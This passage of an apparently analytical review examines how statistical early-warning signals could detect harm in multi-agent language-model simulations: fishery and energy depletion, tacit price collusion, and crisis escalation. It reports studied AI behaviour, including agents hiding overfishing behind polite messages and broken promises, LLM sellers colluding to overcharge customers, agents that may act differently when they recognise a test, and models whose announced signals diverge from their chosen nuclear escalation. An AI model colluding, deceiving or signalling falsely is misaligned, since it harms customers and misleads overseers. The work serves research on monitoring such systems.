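Rehm's results suggest that such false alarms could be common. In one set of runs, agents could write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the ones that passed. Groups of Qwen 3.5 122B agents survived all five runs in the ordinary lake, although their total catch exceeded half of the lake's capacity in an average of 35% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups also survived all five runs, and overshot that level in an average of 18% of rounds. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents without laws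 overshot in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Persistent overshoot is more serious than occasional overshoot, but reaching round 12 doesn't prove that an overshooting group was safe.

Converting the ratio into a forecast can reduce false alarms. A program can start from the current stock, apply the growth rule repeatedly with the latest catch, and count the rounds until the lake is empty. A full lake would last six rounds at a catch of 51, four at 55 and three at 60. A researcher could then wait when many rounds remain and intervene when few do. The forecast assumes that the agents will keep taking the same amount, so it needs updating after every harvest.

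A low ratio can also be dangerous if the agents depend on their catch. In Rehm's simulation, an agent that cannot cover its need for 7 units from its catch and savings leaves the run permanently. Groups of Mistral Large 3 agents without laws never overshot in the ordinary lake and always reached round 12, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents remained. An alarm for the lake would not have gone off, even though most of the agents had left. Detecting both kinds of harm requires a second alarm that tracks each agent's catch and savings.

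### Unknown growth rules and noisy counts

A researcher who does not know the growth rule has to infer it from the run. If the agents take 55 tons and the stock goes from 100 tons to 90, the remaining 45 must have doubled. One accurate observation like this is enough if fish multiply by the same factor at every stock level, but it comes one round too late for the earliest warning. If the agents take 35 tons and the lake refills, the researcher learns only that the fish multiply by at least 1.54. Any larger factor would also refill the lake, so the researcher cannot tell from a well-managed lake how much more its users could take.

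Growth can also vary from round to round. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), the stock multiplies each round by a random factor between 1 and 3, for up to six rounds. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents without a leader never reached the end, while groups that elected leaders reached it in 63% of runs. Although the average factor is 2, a harvest of 50 tons from a full lake leads to an average stock of only 87.5 tons in the next round, because the stock cannot exceed 100 tons however high the factor is. There is also a 5% chance that the factor will be below 1.1, in which case a second harvest of 50 tons would leave less than 5. The ratio of 1 is therefore no longer a safe limit, and a researcher would have to simulate many possible futures and report the share that collapse.

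Errors in counting the fish cause similar problems. Suppose each reading of the stock has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 tons. A group that always takes a safe 45 tons from a full lake will appear to have a ratio above 1 whenever the reading is below 90 tons, which happens in 16% of rounds. Over 12 rounds, 87% of these harmless runs would produce at least one false alarm. Requiring a ratio above 1 in two consecutive rounds cuts this to 22%. For the group that takes 55 tons, this rule would still raise an alarm by round two in at least four runs out of five, one round later than with an accurate count.

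If the software records every catch, a researcher can calculate the stock instead of counting the fish, by starting from 100 tons, subtracting each catch and applying the growth rule. But any error doubles each round as the fish multiply. If two tons of catch go unrecorded, the calculated stock will be 4 tons too high in the next round and 8 tons too high in the one after, unless the lake refills, which removes the error.

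### Slower depletion in an energy reserve

Generic trends have a better chance of warning of depletion when a resource takes longer to run out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents who drew electricity from a shared reserve over 24 rounds. The reserve can hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts at 30, where it renews fastest, with renewal slowing as it empties or fills. The agents need 11 kWh per round from the reserve unless they reduce their demand, but in the scarcest setting it can renew by at most 9.17 kWh per round.

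In that condition, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.04 times the maximum renewal for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.11 times for Grok-4.3 and 1.48 times for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The average reserve fell below 30 kWh between rounds five and seven. In 29 of the 30 runs the reserve became effectively empty, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. An alarm at 30 kWh would therefore have given at least about seven rounds of warning. The agents could not talk to each other. They were told that heavy use could reduce future capacity but were not asked to preserve the reserve.

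In a simplified case where the agents withdrew 11 kWh every round, contributed nothing and caused no wear, the reserve would fall by 1.8 kWh in the first round and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, and run out in the tenth. Five falling readings give a two-sided p-value of 1.7%, so the Mann–Kendall test would detect the decline after round four, six rounds before the reserve ran out. Extending a straight line through the first four readings would put depletion near round 16, about six rounds too late, because the line doesn't account for the slowing renewal.

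However, a falling reserve is not always a bad sign. A full reserve does not renew under this rule, so drawing it down from 60 to 30 is sensible, but the decline would still trigger a trend test. Dividing net withdrawals by current renewal has the same problem, since renewal is zero when the reserve is full. The level at which the reserve renews fastest is a more useful reference point, because falling below it makes further losses harder to replace.

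The experiment cannot show how often such an alarm would be false. When renewal could match demand, the average reserve never fell below the level at which it renews fastest, but those runs had faster renewal from the start. Under the greatest scarcity, the reserve ran out in almost every run, which left too few surviving runs for comparison.

### Behaviour that changes before the stock

Research on people and ecosystems suggests a reason to watch the harvesters more closely than the resource. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals* (2023) cites three studies that modelled an ecosystem together with the people who use it. In these studies, early-warning signals were reliable only in the social data, such as the share of people who favoured conservation, harvesters' average profits, or catch per unit of effort. This evidence comes from models, and catch per unit of effort partly measures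 the stock, since fish are easier to catch when there are more of them.

Living populations can show a similar order of events. In a 2025 experiment with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, movement changed before abundance did, so an ecologist who only counted cells would have noticed the problem later.

In GovSim, harvests must change before the stock does, because the catch in one round determines the stock in the next. Whether anything in the logs changes before the harvests is an open question. Possible signs include an agent's reasoning about taking more, a proposal to raise the limit, or a catch above the agreed limit. To test these signs, a researcher could record when each one first appears, when the ratio first exceeds 1, and when the stock first falls. The researcher would also need to do this for surviving runs, since agents may argue about limits even in groups that do well.

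Agents' messages are easy to misread. In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiment, greedy agents could use polite language to hide their overfishing, and deceptive ones could make promises they did not plan to keep. A score for cooperative tone would probably miss both. The gap between what an agent promised and what it caught is harder to fake, because GovSim publishes the catches.

Some information about the risk of depletion is available before the first harvest. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in their starting instructions how they felt about each other. In two example runs, a group with entirely positive relations split a sustainable catch equally in the first round, while a group with mixed relations overfished. Positive relations also led to better overall results than negative ones in most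 of the three-agent comparisons. In Faulkner and colleagues' simulation, where the leader is chosen before the harvest, GPT-4o groups lasted 1.1 rounds on average under a leader instructed to put itself first, compared with 5.8 under a leader instructed to value the group's reward. Both experiments show that the researchers' instructions can predict the first harvest, but neither shows that agents drift towards overfishing in a detectable way.

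When power is unequal, the most powerful agent's harvest is worth tracking separately. Across Borah's eleven models, the share of the remaining pool that the boss or king took each round correlated at −0.86 with how long the pool lasted. This is weaker evidence for an early warning than it looks, because Borah averaged the share over the whole run. In a run that lasts one round, the average is just the share taken in the harvest that caused the collapse. A fairer test would use the boss or king's share in the first two rounds to predict survival among runs that last more than two rounds.

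*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough equivalent of catch per unit of effort. Its five agents, all small models, have private energy reserves and use energy for every token they generate, with larger models using more. Over up to 30 rounds, they earn energy by correctly answering questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and an agent shuts down when its energy reaches zero. Generating 10,000 tokens uses 300 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 450 for one with 9 billion, so the larger model gains only 50 units if it needs that many tokens to answer a 500-unit question.

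The efficiency ratio in this simulation is the energy an agent earns from jobs divided by the energy it spends. The larger models consistently spent more than they earned, while the three smaller ones stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run of the basic competitive version. Hansen and colleagues calculated the ratio over whole runs, but a researcher could recompute it over the last few rounds and estimate when an agent's energy will run out. That estimate would fluctuate, because one correct answer to a hard question can make up for the energy lost over several rounds.

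Donations make depletion harder to define. An agent that has shut down can start again if another gives it energy, and agents instructed to maximise the group's total sometimes revived others even when this meant shutting down themselves. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether a temporary shutdown counts as depletion. A burst of donations could mean that the group is recovering or that its last reserves are running out. The agents' total energy helps to distinguish the two, because a donation moves energy between agents without adding any.

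## Warning of collusion between pricing agents

In a simulated market, demand and costs determine what the sellers would charge if they competed, and a researcher can compare that price with the actual price in every round. Competition authorities rarely have the cost data to do this, so some look instead for prices that vary too little as a sign of collusion.

### The competitive price, the monopoly price and the collusion index

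Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, works when each seller expects a price cut to cost it more later than it gains now. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied language-model sellers in a market that economists often use to test pricing algorithms. Each unit costs a seller $1, and seller i's share of the customers is

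shareᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where pᵢ is its price, the sum covers all the sellers, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is about $1.92.

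Suppose both sellers charge $1.80 and each earns a profit of 0.327 per round. Either could earn 0.364 in one round by cutting its price to $1.61. If its rival then switched permanently to the competitive price, each would earn 0.223 per round. The cut would then be worthwhile only for a seller that values the next round's profit at less than about 26% of this round's. Keppo and colleagues instructed their patient agents to value it at 95%.

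The collusion index shows where the observed profit lies between the two benchmarks:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price.

| Price charged by both sellers | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 |
| $1.60 | 0.272 | 0.43 |
| $1.80 | 0.327 | 0.91 |
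| $1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 |
| $2.31 | 0.240 | 0.15 |

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) used this index to compare nine language models over 300 rounds. With two sellers, the index averaged 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With three sellers, these averages fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19. Five of the six open-source models had negative averages with two sellers, meaning they earned less than they would have at the competitive price.

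The last row of the table shows a weakness in the index. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers settled at an average price of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. Customers paid 57% more than under competition, but so many stopped buying that the index would be only 0.15. An alarm meant to protect customers should therefore track price as well as profit.

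### Why collusion usually lowers variance

Variance rises as a system approaches a fold, but it usually falls as sellers settle on a shared high price. This applies to both the variance of a price over time and dispersion, the spread between sellers' prices in the same round. Competing sellers undercut each other and follow their costs up and down. Colluding sellers have reasons to leave prices alone, because changes are hard to coordinate and customers may become suspicious if prices move a lot.

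*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005; journal version 2006) turned this idea into a test for cartels. It examined firms that had rigged bids to sell frozen perch to a US defence agency. After the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, while the standard deviation rose by 263%, from $0.078 to $0.283. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose by 332%, from 0.022 to 0.095. The standard deviation of the cost of fresh perch rose by only 52%, so costs do not explain the change.

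Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then looked for groups of neighbouring petrol stations with unusually steady, high prices among 279 stations around Louisville, Kentucky, but found none. The highest coefficient of variation there was only about 1.5 times the lowest, compared with a more than fourfold difference in the perch market. They acknowledge that the stations may have been competing or that the screen may have missed collusion.

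Other economists have applied the same reasoning to dispersion. Imhof's *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (2017) found that bids in a Swiss cartel were closer together when firms rigged them. Switzerland's competition authority reported the same effect in a note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) and uses the coefficient of variation to flag possible cartels.

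The perch data show what happened when a cartel ended, but an early warning has to detect one forming. The difference in price variance also depends partly on changing costs, which competing sellers follow more closely than colluding ones. Many simulations keep costs fixed, so competing sellers' prices can settle too. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, pairs of agents instructed to care only about the current round passed the same stability test as the patient pairs, but their prices settled at $1.47 instead of $1.80. A designer could make the variance screen more informative by varying the cost from round to round.

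### Two markets with the same fall in variance

Two invented markets show why variance needs a companion measure. In both, a unit costs $10 and the competitive price is $11.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers' price ($) | 13 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Colluding sellers' price ($) | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

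In every round, the price in one market is as far above $13 as the price in the other is below it. Any statistic that ignores the direction of price movements is therefore identical for the two markets. The variance falls by 87% in both, from 1.67 in the first six rounds to 0.22 in the last six, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is also the same. The coefficient of variation differs slightly, but only because it divides by the average price. It falls by 58% in the competitive market and 68% in the collusive one.

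The price-cost margin (price minus cost) easily distinguishes the two markets. It starts at an average of $3 in both, then falls to $1.33 for the competing sellers and rises to $4.67 for the colluding ones, with least-squares slopes of −$0.25 and +$0.25 per round, respectively. Falling variance with a rising margin is therefore a much better warning of collusion than falling variance alone.

The slope can still mislead, because sellers sometimes reach a collusive price from above. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe, one seller opened at $5.00 and then moved between $2.50 and $2.00, while the other stayed mostly between $1.80 and $2.00. Both eventually settled at about $1.79. The average margin fell, so a rule that required a rising margin would have missed the collusion. A researcher who knows the competitive price can avoid this mistake by checking whether the margin stops falling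 while it is still above the competitive level.

### Double auctions with and without messages

The evidence on language-model sellers comes almost entirely from simulated markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on trading agents and found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured dispersion directly. Five sellers and five buyers, all GPT-4.1 agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. In each round, sellers could post an ask, the lowest price they would accept, and buyers could post a bid. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, and the paper took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. This benchmark is partly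 a convention, since all ten agents could trade without loss at any price from $80 to $100.

When sellers could message each other, their average ask stayed above $90, and ask dispersion (the standard deviation of the sellers' asks in a round) fell during the run. Without messages, asks were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

This looks like the pattern in the variance screen, but the sellers were not very successful. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Sellers who could exchange messages earned a total of 451, compared with 613 for those who could not, so an index based on profit would rank them as less collusive. An alarm based on asks would have detected an attempt to overcharge that largely failed. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on how the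 researcher defined the outcome.

The way each run starts also limits the lead time. To make runs comparable, the software filled the market with random opening asks between $95 and $100, so high asks in the first few rounds are weak evidence of collusion. If a researcher has to wait ten rounds for the two conditions to separate, at most 20 rounds remain.

In another condition, the instructions included a message from a chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor profit margins. Trade prices averaged $96.26, and the sellers' reasoning showed strong signs of coordination from the start. An alarm based on changes in behaviour would therefore have had little to detect, and a high level of coordination in the first few rounds would have been more informative than a trend.

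### How many sellers, and how long prices take to settle

Keppo and colleagues ran each of their main conditions ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. They treated prices as settled once the gap between any two sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 consecutive rounds. Their published percentages compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The share formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers, so the table also compares each group's prices with the competitive price for its number of sellers.

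| Patient sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers | Average round in which prices passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | never |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a three-seller market, $2.00. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but less than the published percentages suggest. The figure for five sellers is the average of the lowest prices in the final round, and even that average was 15% above the competitive level. The five sellers' prices never settled, so an alarm based on falling dispersion could easily have failed to go off while customers overpaid.

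Differences between sellers changed both the price and the timing. A patient seller paired with one that optimized only for the current round passed the test after 141 rounds on average, with prices 10% above the competitive level. A 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter one took 458 rounds, but prices still ended 21% above the competitive level.

The test requires 100 steady rounds, so prices settled about 100 rounds before they passed it, after roughly 95 rounds with two sellers and 440 with four. In the two-seller run described above, prices settled in round 76 and passed the test in round 176. A rolling window of 20 rounds would first contain only settled prices in round 95, which is 81 rounds before prices passed the test. But both sellers had charged well above $1.47 from the first round, so a researcher who dates the harm from the first high price would have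 had no warning.

Other models settle much faster. In a three-seller run that Lee and Park show, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents came close to the monopoly price within 20 rounds, too soon for a 20-round window to show any change. In a similar run, GPT-5 agents had a price war midway, then recovered to a price above the competitive level. An alarm raised early in that run would have looked false during the price war and correct again by the end.

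The shortest experiment leaves even less room. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a ten-round market much like RiskLab's, in which three sellers with a unit cost of 10 could exchange messages. Collusion-like behaviour appeared in 4 of 15 runs:

- 1 of 5 with basic instructions
- 0 of 5 when the instructions also encouraged sellers to value long-term returns
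- 3 of 5 when they added a patient, reward-seeking persona

With so few runs, the overall rate could plausibly be from 8% to 55%. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion-like if prices trended upwards or if the transaction price stayed at 15 or more. Because an upward trend is part of how they define the outcome, it is not an early warning of that outcome.

### Lead–lag tests and shared costs

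Variance and margins describe the market as a whole. Lead–lag tests, usually called Granger tests, look for signs that one seller responds to another. The test fits two regressions to the second seller's price. The smaller one uses only that seller's own past prices, and the larger one adds the first seller's:

p₂(t) = a + Σ bₖ p₂(t − k) + Σ cₖ p₁(t − k) + error

If the larger regression predicts significantly better, the first seller's price is said to Granger-cause the second's. This means only that the first price helps to predict the second.

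Shared costs can produce the same result even when sellers ignore each other. Suppose two sellers always charge $2 more than their cost, but the first uses the current cost and the second uses the cost from the previous round. If costs are $10, $12, $11, $14 and $13, the first seller charges $12, $14, $13, $16 and $15, and the second charges the same prices one round later. The first seller's price perfectly predicts the second seller's next price. If the researcher has recorded the costs, adding current and past costs to both regressions removes the false link.

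Lee and Park largely avoided this problem by keeping costs fixed and leaving out hidden demand shocks. But their agents may still have shared a habit, such as lowering a high opening price over several rounds, because sellers built on the same model with the same instructions could behave alike. That habit could make their prices move together much as a shared cost would.

Even a genuine link does not imply collusion, since competing sellers also respond to each other when they undercut. A missing link does not rule out collusion either. With three sellers there are six possible links, and GPT-5 agents showed all six in five of their six runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had the highest average collusion index but showed only one link in the run that Lee and Park present as representative, likely because a steady price leaves the test almost no movement to explain. The agents' stated reasoning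 was also not a sufficient signal, because GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour most closely and it still kept prices above the competitive level.

Lead–lag tests also need long runs. Lee and Park allowed for up to five past rounds. With all five, a ten-round run would have only five usable observations to estimate 11 coefficients. Testing six links at the 5% level also gives roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one false link, if the tests are independent.

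The disturbance test described earlier is more direct. In half of the copies, the experimenter cuts one seller's price and observes how its rivals respond. If they match the cut for a while and then return to the high price, they are behaving as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. Lee and Park suggest similar probing but warn that agents may behave differently if they recognise the test.

Some markets with high prices would show no such response. In one of Keppo and colleagues' conditions, one seller could not see its rival's past prices. In the run they describe, that seller held its price at $1.60 while its rival settled at $1.55. It could not have retaliated against a price cut, so the threat that sustains tacit collusion was largely missing. Prices in this condition still ended 7% above the competitive level on average, and an alarm based on low variance and a high margin would not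 distinguish this market from one where both sellers could retaliate.

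## Warning of escalation in simulated crises

A simulated crisis has no growth rule or competitive price to serve as a benchmark. It also has no natural unit, because recalling an ambassador and firing a missile are different kinds of event. Researchers therefore have to give each action a number before they can compute a trend, and their choice of numbers affects how quickly and how suddenly a crisis seems to worsen.

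### From an escalation ladder to a score

An escalation ladder ranks actions from mild to catastrophic. The strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known version in 1965, with 44 rungs. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts 27 possible actions into six levels and gives each level a weight.

| Level | Category | Example | Weight |
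|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | De-escalation | start peace negotiations | −2 |
| 2 | Status quo | send a message | 0 |
| 3 | Posturing | increase military capacity | 4 |
| 4 | Non-violent escalation | impose trade restrictions | 12 |
| 5 | Violent escalation | invade another nation | 28 |
| 6 | Nuclear escalation | launch a nuclear strike | 60 |

The weight for level x is 2ˣ − 4. A nation's score for a round is the sum of its actions' weights, so a nation that builds up its military, restricts trade and opens peace talks scores 4 + 12 − 2 = 14. The simulation's score is the average over all nations.

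These weights make the score depend mostly on the worst actions. Cancelling one nuclear strike takes 30 peaceful moves, but eight nations limited to three moves each can make only 24 in a round.

### Why the variance follows the mean

If an agent chooses at random between status quo and posturing, its average score per action is 2 and the standard deviation is 2. If it chooses at random between violent and nuclear escalation, the average is 44 and the standard deviation is 16. The agent is equally indecisive in both cases, since its options are one level apart, but the variance is 64 times as large in the second. For any two neighbouring levels, the standard deviation is (mean + 4)/3.

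A variance alarm on this score would therefore go off whenever the mean rose, whether or not the agents were recovering more slowly from disturbances. The published results show the same link between runs. They give the average score in the neutral scenario, which starts without a conflict, with a 95% confidence interval that widens as the runs differ more:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 14 |
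|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.15 ± 2.79 | 22.18 ± 3.92 | 26.02 ± 4.69 |
| GPT-4 | 4.85 ± 1.52 | 10.80 ± 2.73 | 5.75 ± 3.26 |
| Claude 2.0 | 2.17 ± 1.00 | 5.10 ± 2.16 | 4.28 ± 1.34 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.23 ± 1.01 | 4.65 ± 1.31 | 4.22 ± 1.60 |

In rounds 1 and 8, models with higher averages always had wider intervals. GPT-4 later broke this pattern when its average fell by almost half but its interval widened. This widening is more interesting than the one for GPT-3.5, because the weights alone would have narrowed GPT-4's interval.

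Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model. A prompt that told the agents to think about de-escalation cut the average score from 6.37 to 2.76 and reduced the spread between runs. Making the model's word choices less random had a similar effect, but that should reduce the spread under any weights. Even with the de-escalation prompt, the score reached 6.5 in the last round, more than twice its average for the whole run, so there was still a rise that a slope could have detected.

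One remedy is to convert each action's weight back to its level, from 1 to 6, by adding 4 and taking the logarithm to base 2. The indecisive agent then has a standard deviation of 0.5 wherever it is on the ladder. The conversion has to come before summing. Three de-escalating actions, for example, total −6, and −6 + 4 is negative, so it has no logarithm.

Using ranks only partly removes the effect of the severity weights, because Kendall's tau still depends on which round has the higher score. Suppose one of two nations invades and the other opens peace talks, for an average weight of 13. In the next round both restrict trade, for an average of 12. The score has fallen, but the average escalation level has risen from 3 to 4. Ranking the scores after averaging doesn't change this. The weighted score measures harm better, since the first round contains an invasion, but the average level is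 more useful for measuring how widely hostility has spread. A researcher could log the average level for trend tests and the highest level in each round for alarms about single actions.

### Eight nations over 14 rounds

Rivera and colleagues gave each of eight fictional nations a history and goals, some of which conflicted. In each run, one language model controlled all eight nations, and a separate model, always GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences of each round. They tested five models in three scenarios (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of 14 rounds for each combination.

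GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156%. The paper reports a 256% increase, but 256% is the final score as a percentage of the first. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over a whole run. The models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from Xu and colleagues in 2025 for 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5.

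In some runs, the average escalation score jumped by more than 50% in a single round. When the score is low, one invasion can cause this, since it adds 28/8 = 3.5 points to the average, a 70% jump from a score of 5. But the jumps were most common with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had higher average scores than Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat. A 50% jump from a score of 20 takes 10 points, more than one nuclear strike adds, so several severe actions must have come in the same round.

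Rivera and colleagues concluded from reading the runs that these jumps were not easily predictable, but they did not test whether a statistic could have predicted them. A simple slope would have done poorly for GPT-4, even on the averages of ten runs. Extending a line through the scores for rounds 1 and 8 gives 15.9 for round 14, but the actual score was 5.75. For GPT-3.5, the same method gives 32.5, and the actual score was 26.0.

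The referee could also have caused some of the escalation. If it described events in alarming terms, all eight nations would read the same summary and might react in the same round. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and lists it among five ways in which wargames with language models can fail. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, similarly ask what caused the escalation in their own game between two nuclear-armed states, and answer "We Don't Know" in their subtitle. Researchers could test the referee's effect by replaying the same actions with a different referee and comparing what the agents do next.

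### Arms build-ups, where slopes work

Military capacity rose steadily with every model and in every scenario. A slope suits this series because capacity is a running total and most actions that raise it add one point, so a nation with three moves per round can only build up its forces gradually. Five consecutive rising readings are enough for a significant Mann–Kendall test, which would leave nine rounds to respond.

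The slope is useful if the goal is to prevent the build-up itself. It is much less useful for predicting war, because capacity also tended to rise in runs without war. War can even make capacity fall. An invasion takes three points of capacity from the attacker and five from the target, which lowers the average over eight nations by one point, the same as if every nation had disarmed by one point. Counting purchases separately from losses would avoid this confusion.

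For nations that start without nuclear weapons, a better warning sign of a nuclear strike is the decision to acquire them, because the simulation doesn't allow a strike without them. This decision comes at least one round before any strike. It adds 12 points to the escalation score, the same as publicly criticising another country, so it doesn't stand out and a researcher would have to track it separately.

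### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games of a two-player crisis, with 329 rounds in total. In each round, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action, called a signal, and privately chose its actual action, which could be different. The software carried out both actions at once, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory. A lead of five points won the game outright.

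The ladder had 30 options with values from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war. Nuclear use began at 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their values.

Nine games had no deadline in their scenario, although they stopped after 40 rounds. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 rounds, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's highest action in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Claude's median highest action was about 850 in both conditions.

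The change in GPT-5.2 is large on any scale, but the values exaggerate it because they are unevenly spaced. The 11 conventional options fall between 3 and 100, while the top five range from 575 to 1000. The median peak rose from the 22nd rung to between the 28th and 29th.

GPT-5.2's actions in deadline games averaged only 200, so its extreme moves were rare. Six of the 12 deadline games ended within two rounds of the limit. Most of these late endings came from a decisive move rather than time running out, since Payne counts 11 of the 12 games as outright wins.

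The deadline may not be the only cause. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the other details. In one deadline scenario, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline itself matters.

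The results are also poorly suited to testing alarms. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, so an alarm for nuclear use that sounded in every game would nearly always be correct. Strategic nuclear war happened only three times, too few to measure how often an alarm would catch it.

### The last three rounds of a game

In the Regime Survival scenario, GPT-5.2 played Gemini with a limit of 20 rounds. GPT-5.2 was losing. Its last three moves were:

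| Round | Announced | Chosen | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

The move in round 18 was a conventional assault. In round 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and the simulation's accident rule turned them into strategic nuclear war. This rule gives any action at 125 or above a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three rungs. Here it rose by three. (Some of the paper's footnotes list 1000 as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main results explain that it chose 725.)

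After round 18, a line through the last two actions would have predicted −15 for round 19, which on Payne's ladder means stopping military activity and proposing a ceasefire. No model chose a negative value in any of the 21 games. A line through the rungs instead of the values would have predicted large military exercises, which is more plausible but still in the wrong direction.

Variance would not have helped either. If GPT-5.2's other recent actions also lay between 80 and 175, their standard deviation was at most 47.5, but its next choice was 645 points above the previous one. A CUSUM that added up unusually severe actions would not have risen in round 18, because GPT-5.2 had just chosen a less severe action. Gemini, which could read recent moves and the written threats, also wrongly forecast an all-out conventional attack.

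These methods failed because GPT-5.2's reason to strike was the approaching deadline. Its preference for restraint could have been just as strong in round 18 as in round 2, as long as it had time to recover the lost territory by other means. In round 19, it explained that "Turn 19 must set conditions for Turn 20". In another game, it used a nuclear weapon in the final round after noting that it was behind and had no later round to recover. A known deadline can lead to such a decision without any earlier loss of stability, and so without critical slowing down.

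Accidents in the simulation can raise a model's chosen escalation level at random. GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war (level 1000), but accidents raised its choices to that level twice, so the warning needs to specify whether it predicts the choice or the war. Past behaviour cannot predict when an accident will happen, but the simulation's rules give the probability. Any accident turns a choice of 950 into 1000, while a choice of 725 reaches 1000 only if the accident is of the largest size.

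### Indicators for a crisis with a deadline

An indicator for these games should combine the time left with the current territorial balance. One simple version is the territory a losing side must gain per round to tie by the deadline. A side that trails by 2 points needs 0.2 per round with ten rounds left, 0.4 with five and 1.0 with two. If its conventional moves have never gained more than 0.5 in a round, they are no longer enough once only three rounds remain. An alarm could sound at that point, even if every action so far had been mild.

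Payne did not test this proposed indicator. It fits the Regime Survival game and two others in which GPT-5.2 escalated sharply while behind near the end, but it was based on those same games. It would also produce false alarms, because one side is usually behind as a deadline approaches and not every model responds the same way. Claude, for example, peaked at exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 games and never chose 1000.

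A warning based on the clock would also miss early attacks. In the scenario that rewarded striking first, which had a limit of 15 rounds, Gemini chose 1000 in round 4. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in round 5, and an accident raised it to 1000. The scenario's instructions were a better warning than the clock and were available before the game began.

Gaps between announced and actual moves are another candidate. Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points.

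| Model | Matched | Action more severe | Action less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

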